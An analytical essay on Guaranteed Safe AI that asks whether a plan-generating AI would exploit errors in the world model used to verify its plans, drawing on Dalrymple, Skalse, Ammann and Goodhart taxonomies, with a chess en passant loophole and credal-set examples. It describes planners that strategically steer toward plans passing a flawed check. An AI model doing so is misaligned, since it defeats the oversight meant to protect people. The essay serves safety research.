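# Whether a plan-generating AI acts as an adversary to the world model that checks it

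## How a world model is used to check an AI's plans

In AI research, a world model is a description of how the world responds to actions, precise enough for a computer to derive predictions from it. Under some proposals for controlling powerful AI, an AI system produces plans, and people let a plan go ahead only if the world model and a formal statement of what counts as acceptable together show that it is safe. These proposals are attractive because people have to trust only the check, and don't have to trust the system that wrote the plan or understand how it works.

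World models contain errors, though, and an unsafe plan will pass the check if an error makes it look safe. How often this happens depends on how the AI system chooses its plans. If its choices are unrelated to the errors, it will occasionally propose such a plan. If its goals or its search favour plans that exploit the errors, it may propose them far more often than any test of the model's accuracy would suggest, and it will in effect be an adversary of the model.

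The main proposal of this kind is Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

### The four parts

The *planner* is the AI that generates plans. Its goals and knowledge may differ from those of the people who check it. The *checking model* is the world model that predicts a plan's effects before anyone approves the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues call it the world model, but the longer name distinguishes it from any world model the planner itself has. The *safety specification* states formally which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves that, relative to the checking model, a plan meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does.

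One of the paper's examples is the synthesis of DNA and other biological molecules. With a planner in the loop it would run roughly like this:

1. The planner proposes a sequence, say for a new enzyme.
2. The checking model, which here relates molecular structure to disease, predicts what the molecule could do.
3. The verifier computes an upper bound on the probability of an outcome that the safety specification forbids, such as a usable component of a pathogen.
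4. If the bound lies below a threshold that people fixed beforehand, the laboratory makes the molecule. Otherwise it refuses.

The threshold is a social choice, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate over it.

The paper's appendix expresses this arrangement in symbols. A policy π is a rule that uses past observations and actions to select the next action, so it covers plans that adapt as they unfold. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because choosing a single distribution may require more knowledge than anyone has. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permissible range.

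Each part can be more or less rigorous. The weakest verifiers on the paper's scale of 0 to 10 do only ad hoc testing, and the strongest produce a proof short enough for a person to read. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can at least measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. World models have their own scale, with black-box simulators trained on data near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physics. The top level uses no world model, only a specification that must hold in every possible world. A real system would mix these levels. An engineer might have a rigorous model of a sensor and a much weaker one of the people around it, and most of the serious errors would probably be in the weaker model.

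Checking a proof is easier than finding one. A proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so an untrusted AI, possibly the planner itself, can search for the proof. This greatly reduces what people have to trust, but they still have to trust the world model and the specification.

### Origins and present state

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as "davidad", first sketched the design under the name Open Agency Architecture. He drew on Eric Drexler's idea of building a safe AI system from interacting parts that separately specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. Dalrymple wrote the 2024 paper with sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It broadened the design into a family of approaches that includes several of the co-authors' own research agendas.

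The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, funded the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. The original aim was close to the arrangement above. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, says the first version aimed to show frontier AI doing economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers". By April 2025, nine British teams had funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

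The programme has since changed a good deal. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the strand that was to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. The £18 million set aside for that strand went into mathematical tools instead. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. They were based on the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

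The remaining work is a toolkit for formal modelling and proof, plus applications that begin with cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists a further call, which accepts proposals for its current cycle until 31 October 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

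Ammann's second reason for the change, after the speed of AI progress, is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The full arrangement, with a powerful general planner behind a gate, is therefore still a proposal, and ARIA's programme will probably not test it directly. Ammann also lists the trustworthiness of the AI agents as an open question for the programme. The approach assumes that they can speed up formal work without being trusted blindly, but she writes that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

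### A correct proof about the wrong world

The verifier evaluates ψ(π, m), the value of the specification under the world model. The people affected by the plan care about the specification's value under the true dynamics of the world, which the definition doesn't include. A plan can therefore still do harm after a computer has checked every line of the proof and found no fault, if one of the premises is false.

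This has already happened with ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers hacked through physical properties of the hardware, and they cite a review of Rowhammer, an attack in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about a program usually assumes that memory keeps the values the program wrote. If an attacker breaks that assumption, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the machine. But Ammann points to an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, so the premises behind those proofs were evidently good enough.

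*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, accepts that the guarantees are about a model. It quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who objects that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and answers that a model can be inexact and still sound, meaning that its bounds hold in reality even where they are loose.

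Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that every safety strategy rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, but it only supports writing assumptions down, not believing them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Even so, the accurate model might exist only inside the planner, and the gate would then check plans against a worse one.

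Their most concrete reply is that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and there is reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 90%.

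The formula works as long as ε describes the steps that the policy actually takes. Engineers will presumably estimate ε by comparing the model with reality on a sample of situations. But the policy may lead to situations unlike those in the sample, or it may stay among similar ones and pass through the few where the model is wrong.

### The chess example

Joar Skalse, joint lead author of the 2024 paper, gave a chess example while discussing the paper on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often debate. Suppose people want to be sure that a chess-playing AI cannot lose within n moves. They could have testers play against it to find ways to beat it, then train the AI against whatever the testers find. This gives a weak guarantee, because there may be strategies that no tester thought of.

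Alternatively, they could train a second network that models only the rules of chess. Skalse notes that one could write the rules down instead, but sets that aside for the sake of the argument. Learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well, so this network could be very accurate, and ordinary statistics would bound the fraction of positions and moves it gets wrong. The verifier would then prove that, under the learned rules, the AI cannot lose within n moves.

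Skalse is right that a proof improves on testing. It covers every strategy an opponent could follow under the learned rules, including those the testers would have missed, and outsiders can audit its assumptions more easily. But he concedes that the world model will probably contain some errors, and that "the chess AI might be targeting these errors". As a partial remedy, he proposes comparing the model's predictions with the actual game and, at the first contradiction, shutting the AI down or switching to a safe mode. He does not say how likely the targeting is or what would cause it. He assumes that the world model will not make a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until misbehaving is to its advantage, but he allows that the AI under verification might.

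To illustrate targeting, suppose the network has imperfectly learned *en passant*, the rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it. In a few kinds of position, the network wrongly treats the capture as illegal. Suppose also that a policy advances a pawn two squares in one of these positions. On a real board, the opponent captures *en passant* and forces checkmate. The model doesn't include that reply, so the verifier checks every reply the model permits, finds no loss, and issues a valid proof.

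A policy like this is a *loophole plan*, which passes the check but would violate the safety specification in reality. Its *hidden harm* is the amount by which the real harm exceeds the checking model's prediction. If the harm is the chance of losing within n moves, and the model predicts a chance of zero when a strong opponent would win nine games out of ten, the hidden harm is 0.9. A plan can have hidden harm without being a loophole plan, as when the specification allows a 5% chance of losing, the model predicts 0%, and the true chance is 3%. Many model errors don't create loophole plans. A network that wrongly gives the opponent an extra capture only makes the verifier too strict, and an error about positions that the policy never reaches changes nothing.

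The chess AI might submit the flawed policy by accident. The flaw might make that sort of policy easier to certify than others, so a search for certifiable policies tends to find it. Or the AI might know the real rules and deliberately submit the policy in order to lose.

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues comes close to this problem but does not address it directly. They warn about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write that a formal stand-in for "harm" may agree with human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it under optimisation, so a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is a strong optimiser or planner. Their concerns about the world model are mostly complexity, novel situations and learned models that are confidently wrong. Yet a planner's output is checked against the specification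 and the world model together, and it is hard to see why optimisation would put pressure on only one of them. Their argument against relying on tests, that an adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, also applies to estimates of a world model's error rate, because those estimates come from tests.

The nearest thing to a safeguard is their proposal that, for models based on physics, the specification should also require the system to stay within the domain where the theory is known to be accurate. For learned models, Skalse similarly wants to prove safety only for situations that are, in some sense, within the range of the training data. Both conditions would keep a planner out of situations that the model doesn't cover. Neither would close the *en passant* loophole, since it can occur in an ordinary position. If such gaps are rare, a planner whose choices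 are unrelated to them will seldom hit one, and Skalse's statistical bound means roughly what it appears to mean. Their rarity offers much less protection if the planner's search tends to lead to them.

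## What would make the planner an adversary

The worry that a planner might tend to find the checking model's errors is older than Guaranteed Safe AI. It appears in a comment under Dalrymple's post on the Open Agency Architecture, where a reader restated part of the plan and listed some obvious difficulties. One was that "something that can find that policy is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". The theorem here is that the policy is safe under the checking model. The commenter didn't explain the remark, and thought such a theorem might be somewhat useful even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligent adversary.

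Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. The checking model passes some harmful plans.
2. The planner's choice concentrates on those plans.
3. The concentration grows as the planner becomes more capable.
4. Nothing later in the process catches the harmful plans.

A sound model would make premise 1 false, but the premise is hard to dispute for a learned model, and Skalse concedes it in his chess example. He proposes a shutdown at the first wrong prediction to make premise 4 false. That works if the error shows while people can still reverse the harm, as when a factory can stop a production line, but not if a laboratory has already released a pathogen.

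Premise 2 is the crucial one. Without it, the objection is only that models are imperfect, which is true of every model engineers already rely on. Engineers can tolerate a low *base rate*, which is the share of loophole plans among passing plans from a stated reference distribution. Suppose the base rate is one in 100,000 and a laboratory carries out 1,000 passing plans. If the planner's choices are unrelated to the model's errors, the chance that at least one is a loophole plan is about 1%. If the planner's choices make loophole plans a hundred times as common, the chance is about 63%, even though the model is as accurate as before.

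Premise 3 also depends on premise 2, since there has to be some concentration before it can grow. Even then, it won't necessarily grow, because a more capable planner is better at finding both flaws and good plans that don't rely on them.

### Blind, goal-driven and strategic selection

Selection is *blind* when the choice among passing plans is statistically independent of the world model's errors. A planner selects blindly if it picks at random from the certified chess policies, or if it picks the shortest one and length is unrelated to the errors.

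In *goal-driven selection*, the planner chooses the plan that best serves some goal from those that pass the model's check, and it has no representation of the model's errors. Suppose it prefers chess policies that win quickly. Because the model is missing the *en passant* rule, some pawn advances look safer than they are. Policies that rely on these advances look faster than more careful ones, so the planner will favour them.

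In *strategic selection*, the planner uses a representation of the checker's errors to find plans that pass. It might know the real rules, find positions where the learned network gets them wrong, and build a policy around one of those positions. Its goal could still be to win, only faster, by taking a risk that the safety specification forbids. Researchers disagree about whether a capable planner would look for such errors.

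The word "adversary" fits strategic selection best, but people also use it for a worst-case assumption, which isn't a kind of selection. An analyst may assume, for a calculation, that the planner will submit the worst plan that passes, and then check whether the guarantee still holds. If it does, it covers a blind planner as well as a strategic one. The assumption isn't a claim about the planner's motives, and an analyst can want that margin while believing that the planner is harmless.

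The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes a similar argument about adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed mathematically to fool an image classifier. It says they matter "separately from whether we pragmatically expect to face an adversary", because they show that the classifier has learned something other than the category people had in mind. Likewise, if a harmful plan passes a checking model, the model is wrong about that plan, whoever found it. But we can't infer from the existence of such a plan how often a given planner will choose it, so people who agree that the worst case is bad can still disagree about premise 2.

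The comment on the Open Agency Architecture seems to involve more than one of these meanings. Its literal claim is that anything able to find the policy puts pressure on the theorem, which could be true of a planner with no interest in the checker. But it also describes the hope that the plan's cautious modelling would expose whatever an unfriendly AI was trying to slip past people, and such an attempt would be strategic selection.

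### Moving the error

One way to tell the three kinds apart is to change where the world model is wrong, keep the planner's goal fixed, and see whether the chosen plan shifts toward the new error and how fast.

In the chess example, experimenters could repair the *en passant* rule and make the network wrongly forbid some other move, such as promoting a pawn to a knight. This changes which policies pass, so any planner's output may change. The relevant measure is how often the planner now submits policies that fail because of knight promotions. A planner that selects blindly will do so at the new base rate. A goal-driven planner will do so more often, provided that ignoring knight promotions helps it win quickly and that it has searched again with the altered checker. A strategic planner may switch as soon as it learns of the change, before submitting any trial policies. The number of plans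 a planner must test against the checker before it uses the new gap is therefore a rough measure of how fast it adapts to the change.

Some familiar cases show how the test works:

- A random fuzzing tool feeds arbitrary inputs to a program to see whether it crashes. Move the bug, and the tool generates the same inputs as before. Its choices are blind even though attackers use such tools. The attacker who keeps the inputs that cause a crash is the one doing the selecting.
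- Water behind a dam leaks through a crack. Move the crack and the leak moves too, as soon as water reaches the new place. Water has no representation of the dam, and it has no goal except in the loose sense that it flows downhill, but it behaves like a goal-driven planner. It also follows only some errors, because a crack above the waterline doesn't leak.
- A tax adviser who has read the code recommends an arrangement that it fails to cover. If the legislature closes that gap and accidentally opens another, the adviser can read the amendment and recommend a new arrangement before any client has tried it. This is strategic selection, and it requires no hostility towards the tax authority.

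The dam example shows that a planner can be dangerous without malice, since water can drain a reservoir without intending to. But engineers can calculate where water will press and how hard, and they can't do that for someone who studies the drawings to find what they missed.

The test can misclassify planners. A strategic planner that has no information about the change will keep using the old gap, so it may look less responsive than it is. One that detects signs of an experiment may avoid the planted error. A goal-driven planner that can simulate the checker internally could run thousands of trials without submitting any, which would make it look strategic from outside. The result also applies only to the planted errors, and the real ones may be of a different kind.

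### Four ways for a measure to fail

The failures known as Goodhart's law have more than one cause, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides them into four kinds. Its set-up closely resembles a gate. A regulator cares about the true value G(s) of each state s but can act only on a measure M(s), and permits the states for which M(s) ≥ c. If we read "state" as "plan", M is the safety the checking model predicts and c is the pass mark.

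*Regressional* effects occur because a high measurement is partly luck. In the simplest version, M equals G plus random noise. States with a very high M tend to have both a high G and a lot of favourable noise, so G will be predictably lower than M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.

This happens even under blind selection, because the gate favours plans that the model is too optimistic about. Suppose a checking model clears every safe plan and wrongly clears 1% of harmful ones. If 10% of all proposals are harmful, about one in 900 passing plans is harmful. If 99% of proposals are harmful, about half of the passing plans are harmful. So a blind planner isn't necessarily safe. *Embedded Agency* regards regressional effects as the easiest to deal with, since Bayes' theorem supplies the correction, but for a gate the correction requires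 an estimate of how many proposals are harmful.

*Extremal* effects occur when optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. People may have fitted a simple curve to a range of data in which the terms they left out were small. Or the relationship may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design tolerance and the gauge starts to read too low. *Embedded Agency* adds that the problem doesn't arise with typical outputs, and that the change can be sharp, which makes an extremal effect harder to anticipate than a regressional one.

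Choosing plans by how well they meet a goal is the obvious source of extremal effects, since the cheapest or fastest plan is often an unusual one. In Manheim and Garrabrant's description of these effects, the measure itself takes extreme values. A planner whose plans must pass a check maximises its own goal instead, and only has to reach the pass mark on the check. Whether this leads it to plans that the checking model judges inaccurately depends on how the goal is related to the model's errors.

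*Causal* effects occur when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. If a regulator uses a wind-speed model to decide where to build windmills, the windmills may slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, gives an example from AI. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length yields longer answers that aren't any better.

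If a checking model has learned from passive observation that two things go together, its predictions may be wrong for any plan that changes one of them, however the plan was selected, even blindly. A world model of the sort Dalrymple and colleagues propose takes actions as inputs, so it should in principle predict the effects of interventions, but only as well as its causal structure allows.

*Adversarial* effects occur when an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant say the agent can do this through the other mechanisms, by making regressional effects worse, creating extremal ones or intervening causally. The term therefore describes how an error arises, and the error may be of any sort.

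One of their models is very close to a strategic planner behind a gate. The regulator's measure is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the true value to the regulator and X is the measurement error. The agent sees this choice of measure and then selects states by M_A = G_A · X, the product of its own goal and the regulator's error. Take three plans, each worth −1 to the regulator, with a pass mark of 0:

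| Plan | Value to the agent (G_A) | Error (X) | Agent's score (M_A) | Regulator's score (M_R) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| C | −3 | −2 | 6 | −3 | No |

The agent proposes A and C, which score equally well on its measure. The gate removes C, leaving A, which is good for the agent and bad for the regulator. The agent's measure correlates with its goal only among the states that the regulator lets through. Over all states, the two are uncorrelated if the errors average zero, so selecting on the measure looks pointless. An actual planner could search directly for plans that pass the gate and serve its goal, but the example shows how a regulator's own filter can complete the agent's selection.

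Besides strategic selection, the adversarial category includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In a cobra effect, the regulator gives the agent a reason to score well on a measure, and the agent's efforts then make the measure less reliable. In one version, the agent only applies selection pressure to the measure and doesn't need to know where the measure is wrong. A planner trained to get plans past the checking model could be goal-driven and still fit that description.

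*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a narrower definition of an adversary, in which the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". It judged the models in its 2022 experiments too weak to do this, and warned that its scaling laws might no longer hold once models could.

### Dalrymple's forecast

Of the four kinds, Dalrymple expected causal and regressional effects in the near term. In the long term, he wrote, "it might be Adversarial Goodhart". He was commenting on Buck's December 2022 post, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.

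He didn't expect extremal effects in either period. They would occur only if none of the answers people approve of most were also among the most useful, and he thought some would be. He allowed for an exception if people can't be convinced of some useful truths. Erik Jenner, to whom he was replying, remained unsure, because people may prefer simple answers that are easy to evaluate but false.

The forecast was about human approval, so it doesn't transfer directly to a formal world model. Writing as davidad, Dalrymple explained that he was concerned about the gap between a rater's click and what a whole research group would conclude about the same answer with unlimited time. The forecast may also not reflect his current view of AI risk. Vendrov reports in *Ivan Vendrov’s Shortform* that Dalrymple has since moved strongly away from believing that AI poses an existential risk, because models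 seem to be acquiring a natural concept of the good. If Vendrov's account is right, Dalrymple would presumably now put less weight on the adversarial case.

His reason for discounting extremal effects is also less reassuring for a gate. He granted that some of the most highly approved answers would be useless, even if others were as useful as possible. Similarly, many excellent plans may pass the gate, but that doesn't determine which plan the planner will submit.

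The same discussion covers how people should use a checking model. Dalrymple argued that training on ratings can break the correlation between what raters like and what is true, whereas filtering finished outputs preserves it. Sam Marks illustrated this with a toy model that mixes three components: one gives answers that are true and persuasive, one gives answers that are only true, and one gives answers that are only persuasive. Filtering for persuasiveness raises the average truth of the answers. Training for persuasiveness puts all the weight on the most persuasive component, and if that component's answers are only persuasive, average truth falls to zero. Marks doubted that this explains much of what happens in practice. Buck pointed out that if training also penalises drift from the original model, it amounts to giving more weight to outputs the overseer likes, and he saw no general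 reason why that would be worse than picking the best of several samples.

A gate is a filter, so Dalrymple's argument supports using one, at least if nobody also trains the planner on the gate's verdicts. But the argument depends on outputs being chosen without regard to the filter's mistakes. Another participant, LawrenceC, imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one bad sentence with a mistaken score of 100,000. Someone who picks at random from the sentences scoring above 99 has about a one in 10,000 chance of getting the bad one, while a system that maximises the score will produce it every time. With a gate, the planner picks the sentence, and if the bad one happens to serve its goal best, it will choose that one from the 10,001 that pass, even though the score isn't part of its goal.

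## Models that are sound whatever the planner wants

If the checking model never passes a harmful plan, premise 1 of the objection is false. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI propose achieving this without exact predictions by using a set of models wide enough to include the true one. A verifier would then judge each plan by the model under which the plan does worst.

Let M be the set of models and m* the true dynamics of the world. Take ψ(π, m) to be the probability that plan π meets the safety specification under model m, and let δ be the risk that people have agreed to accept. The verifier passes π only if ψ(π, m) ≥ 1 − δ for every m in M. The guarantee then takes two lines to prove:

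1. If π passes, then ψ(π, m) ≥ 1 − δ for every m in M.
2. Since m* is in M, ψ(π, m*) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof does not depend on how the planner found π. The planner could have picked it at random, or spent years searching for the worst plan that passes, with access to both M and m*. The bound covers every plan, whereas a statistical bound like Skalse's covers plans drawn from some distribution, which a planner can avoid. All the difficulty therefore lies in the assumption that m* is in M.

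### Soundness and precision

In formal methods, a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that safety guarantees need soundness much more than completeness. Her simplest example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This model can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't.

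A bound like this might come from an energy calculation. If a 1 kW heater runs for ten minutes in a tank holding 10 kg of water, it supplies 600 kJ, which can raise the water's average temperature by about 14 degrees. If that average starts between 15 and 20 degrees, it ends below 35, however the water circulates. The calculation doesn't require the exact starting temperature. This is Ammann's answer to Dickson, who thinks that guarantees about the physical world would require detailed and complete data on initial conditions.

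The bound assumes the heater is the only source of heat. A plan that adds a chemical that reacts violently with water would invalidate the bound. Engineers would have to include such reactions in the model or prevent the planner from adding anything to the tank.

Ammann's more ambitious example is a test for whether a virus can infect people. She says Dickson's critique implies that predicting virulence would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. She replies that guaranteeing harmlessness requires much less: modelling how each protein the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can help the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect a human.

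The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, as Ammann acknowledges. A broader version, which flags DNA fragments whose proteins bind strongly to human membrane proteins, would also catch many useful drugs. She suggests building a collection of antibodies that neutralise the flagged proteins, and refusing to synthesise a fragment only if no antibody works against its protein. That would allow some of the rejected plans, but the guarantee would then depend on the antibodies working and reaching patients in time.

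A sound model can still be useless, because a model that allows any action to lead to any outcome certainly includes the truth but makes the verifier reject every plan. Dalrymple and colleagues also don't strictly require soundness. In their definition of a Guaranteed Safe AI system, the world model should cover all relevant effects and overapproximate them conservatively "if feasible". A system could therefore meet the definition with a model that lets harmful plans pass.

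### Credal sets

When engineers can't justify a single probability distribution, they can use a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes credal sets as a conservative extension of Bayesian probability that represents uncertainty with ranges. They combine ordinary risk, to which people can assign probabilities, with Knightian uncertainty, to which people can't.

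Suppose a laboratory wants to run a reactor with a new kind of seal and will accept a 1% chance of a leak. It has two theories about the seal. Under theory 1, cold makes it brittle, and under theory 2, heat softens it. The engineers are 99% confident of theory 1.

| Plan | Leak risk, theory 1 | Leak risk, theory 2 | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run cold | 20% | 0.1% | 19.8% | 20% |
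| Run hot | 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% | 20% |
| Run warm at low pressure | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

A verifier that uses the weighted average passes the hot plan. If theory 2 is true and the planner knows it, the planner can choose the hot plan and cause a leak one time in five. A verifier that uses the credal set passes only the warm plan, whose risk is below 1% under both theories and therefore under every mixture of them. But if theory 1 is true, as the engineers expect, using the credal set means they run a plan with a 0.8% risk instead of one with a 0.1% risk, and probably lose some output too.

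The world models that Dalrymple calls "infra-Bayesian" mostly rely on this idea. The name comes from a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, one of several versions of credal sets that researchers developed independently. Dalrymple leaves out the theory's most ambitious branch, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about. He considers it philosophically promising but expects that policies based on it would violate conservative safety properties.

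The formula (1 − ε)^n can also be interpreted using a credal model in which, at each step, anything may happen with probability up to ε. If ε is large enough to cover the model's error in every situation a plan could reach, the formula holds even for a hostile planner.

Human behaviour is harder to describe with a probability distribution than a seal is. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check the plan against all of them. This keeps the model readable, but if the sets have to include too many behaviours, no useful plan may pass the check.

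### Would some model in the set expose a hostile plan?

The comment under Dalrymple's post that raised the worry about adversarial pressure also described how credal sets might withstand it. In its summary, people build a world model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects such as strawberries and plates. They interpret it conservatively, as a convex set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". A policy counts as safe only if it does its job, with no other high-level effect, under every model in the set.

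The hope is that at least one model in the set captures whatever effect an unfriendly AI is hiding, at a level people care about. If so, the policy fails in the worst case, and the AI can't prove the theorem it needs.

Convexity contributes less to this than the summary might suggest. The chance of harm under a mixture of two models is a weighted average of the chances under each, so it can't exceed the larger one. Mixing the laboratory's two theories won't add a third way for the seal to fail if both leave it out.

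A set of theories can do somewhat better if the verifier must allow for a different one governing each step. Suppose one theory allows the seal to fail but not the alarm, and the other allows the alarm to fail but not the seal. The verifier then has to allow for a failed seal followed by a failed alarm, although neither theory predicts both. This could expose a plan that relies on a combination of known weaknesses, but not one that relies on a mechanism missing from every theory. People therefore still have to include the relevant mechanisms, at least in a crude form.

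The comment's author had doubts about this. The set must keep enough ordinary probability for workable policies to exist, but also contain enough of the worst case to stop an unfriendly AI. No policy would pass if it had to survive the literal worst case of random heat motion. The author told Dalrymple that the proposal relied heavily on the assumption that one set could meet both requirements. If it could, the author argued, there should be a toy example in which the only policies that pass optimise in some new and milder way. Dalrymple reportedly agreed that this should be possible and said it was on his list of things to demonstrate.

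### Errors that are small everywhere

The two-line proof assumes that the set contains reality itself, not just something "pretty close to reality". But a close match can be enough if it is close for every plan.

Let u(x) be the true value of plan x and v(x) a proxy for it, with |u(x) − v(x)| ≤ ε for every x. Let x′ be the plan with the highest proxy value and x* the plan with the highest true value. Then

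u(x′) ≥ v(x′) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because x′ maximises v. So however strongly an optimiser maximises the proxy, the true value of its choice is at most 2ε below the best achievable value.

A planner behind a gate maximises its own goal, so this result does not bound how much value its plans have for people. A simpler bound applies to their safety. If the model's predicted probability of harm is never off by more than ε, then no plan's true probability of harm exceeds the prediction by more than ε. People who will accept a 1% risk and know that ε is 0.2 percentage points can set the gate's threshold at 0.8%, and no plan that passes will have more than a 1% risk.

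The planner can therefore do serious damage only if the model is badly wrong about at least one plan the planner can find. In the *en passant* example, the model predicted no chance of losing when the true chance was 0.9. So its uniform error was at least 0.9, even if it judged nearly every chess position correctly. Average accuracy, which tests usually measure, hardly limits uniform error.

Small errors can also add up. If a model's distribution at each step is off by at most 0.001, its estimate of the chance of harm over 100 steps can be off by about 0.1. And ε must be small compared with the accepted risk. If a laboratory accepts a one-in-a-million chance of making a pathogen, an error of one in a thousand is much too large to correct for by lowering the threshold.

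### Can anyone show that the set contains the truth?

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University whom Ammann quotes among the critics, says that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". An open world is one where things can happen that the modellers didn't foresee. A proof of safety would need a perfect account of what the modellers don't know, and he considers that impossible.

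This seems correct as a claim about proof. The guarantee assumes that m* is in M, and the verifier can't derive that from M. Testing doesn't establish it either. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 0.1%. But soundness requires no uncovered error in any case a planner might choose.

Some premises, however, are much better supported than others. Conservation of energy has survived far more scrutiny than any learned simulator. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, the physics behind the tank's temperature bound is secure, but the premise about what else is in the tank is weak.

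Ammann replies to Dietterich mostly by proposing weaker requirements. A specification can list states that a particular system must not enter, without defining safety in general. She also describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative backup. The verifier has to show only that the backup could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. If two more steps under the advanced controller would make recovery impossible, the backup takes over at the next step.

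This helps by shortening the period over which the model has to be right, but it still depends on the premise, because engineers need a model to work out which states are recoverable. Ammann also relies on a monitor that watches for wrong predictions, much as Skalse proposed for chess. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, replied under her post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if people believed they had a guarantee.

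That is a little unfair, since a monitor can test the premise behind a conditional guarantee. But he is right that people who install a monitor concede something. They expect that the model might be unsound and rely partly on catching harmful plans later, so they deny premise 4, not premise 1. Dietterich (2025) goes further in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, treating safety in open worlds as a matter of detecting anomalies and near misses and adapting to them, with a design that is never finished.

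### How many useful plans would survive

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is about feasibility. His *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the time asking directly which threats matter and why. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations could be feasible without being vacuous.

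Suppose, for example, that the model allows a pedestrian standing one metre from a car's path to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. That is roughly sound for people on foot, though not for sprinters. The pedestrian could reach the car's path in a third of a second. A car that starts braking immediately, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 8 km/h or less. The verifier would therefore limit the car to that speed whenever it passed someone standing at the kerb. Human drivers pass at several times that speed because they assume that people rarely step out without looking. That assumption is usually true, but a model that relied on it would not be sound.

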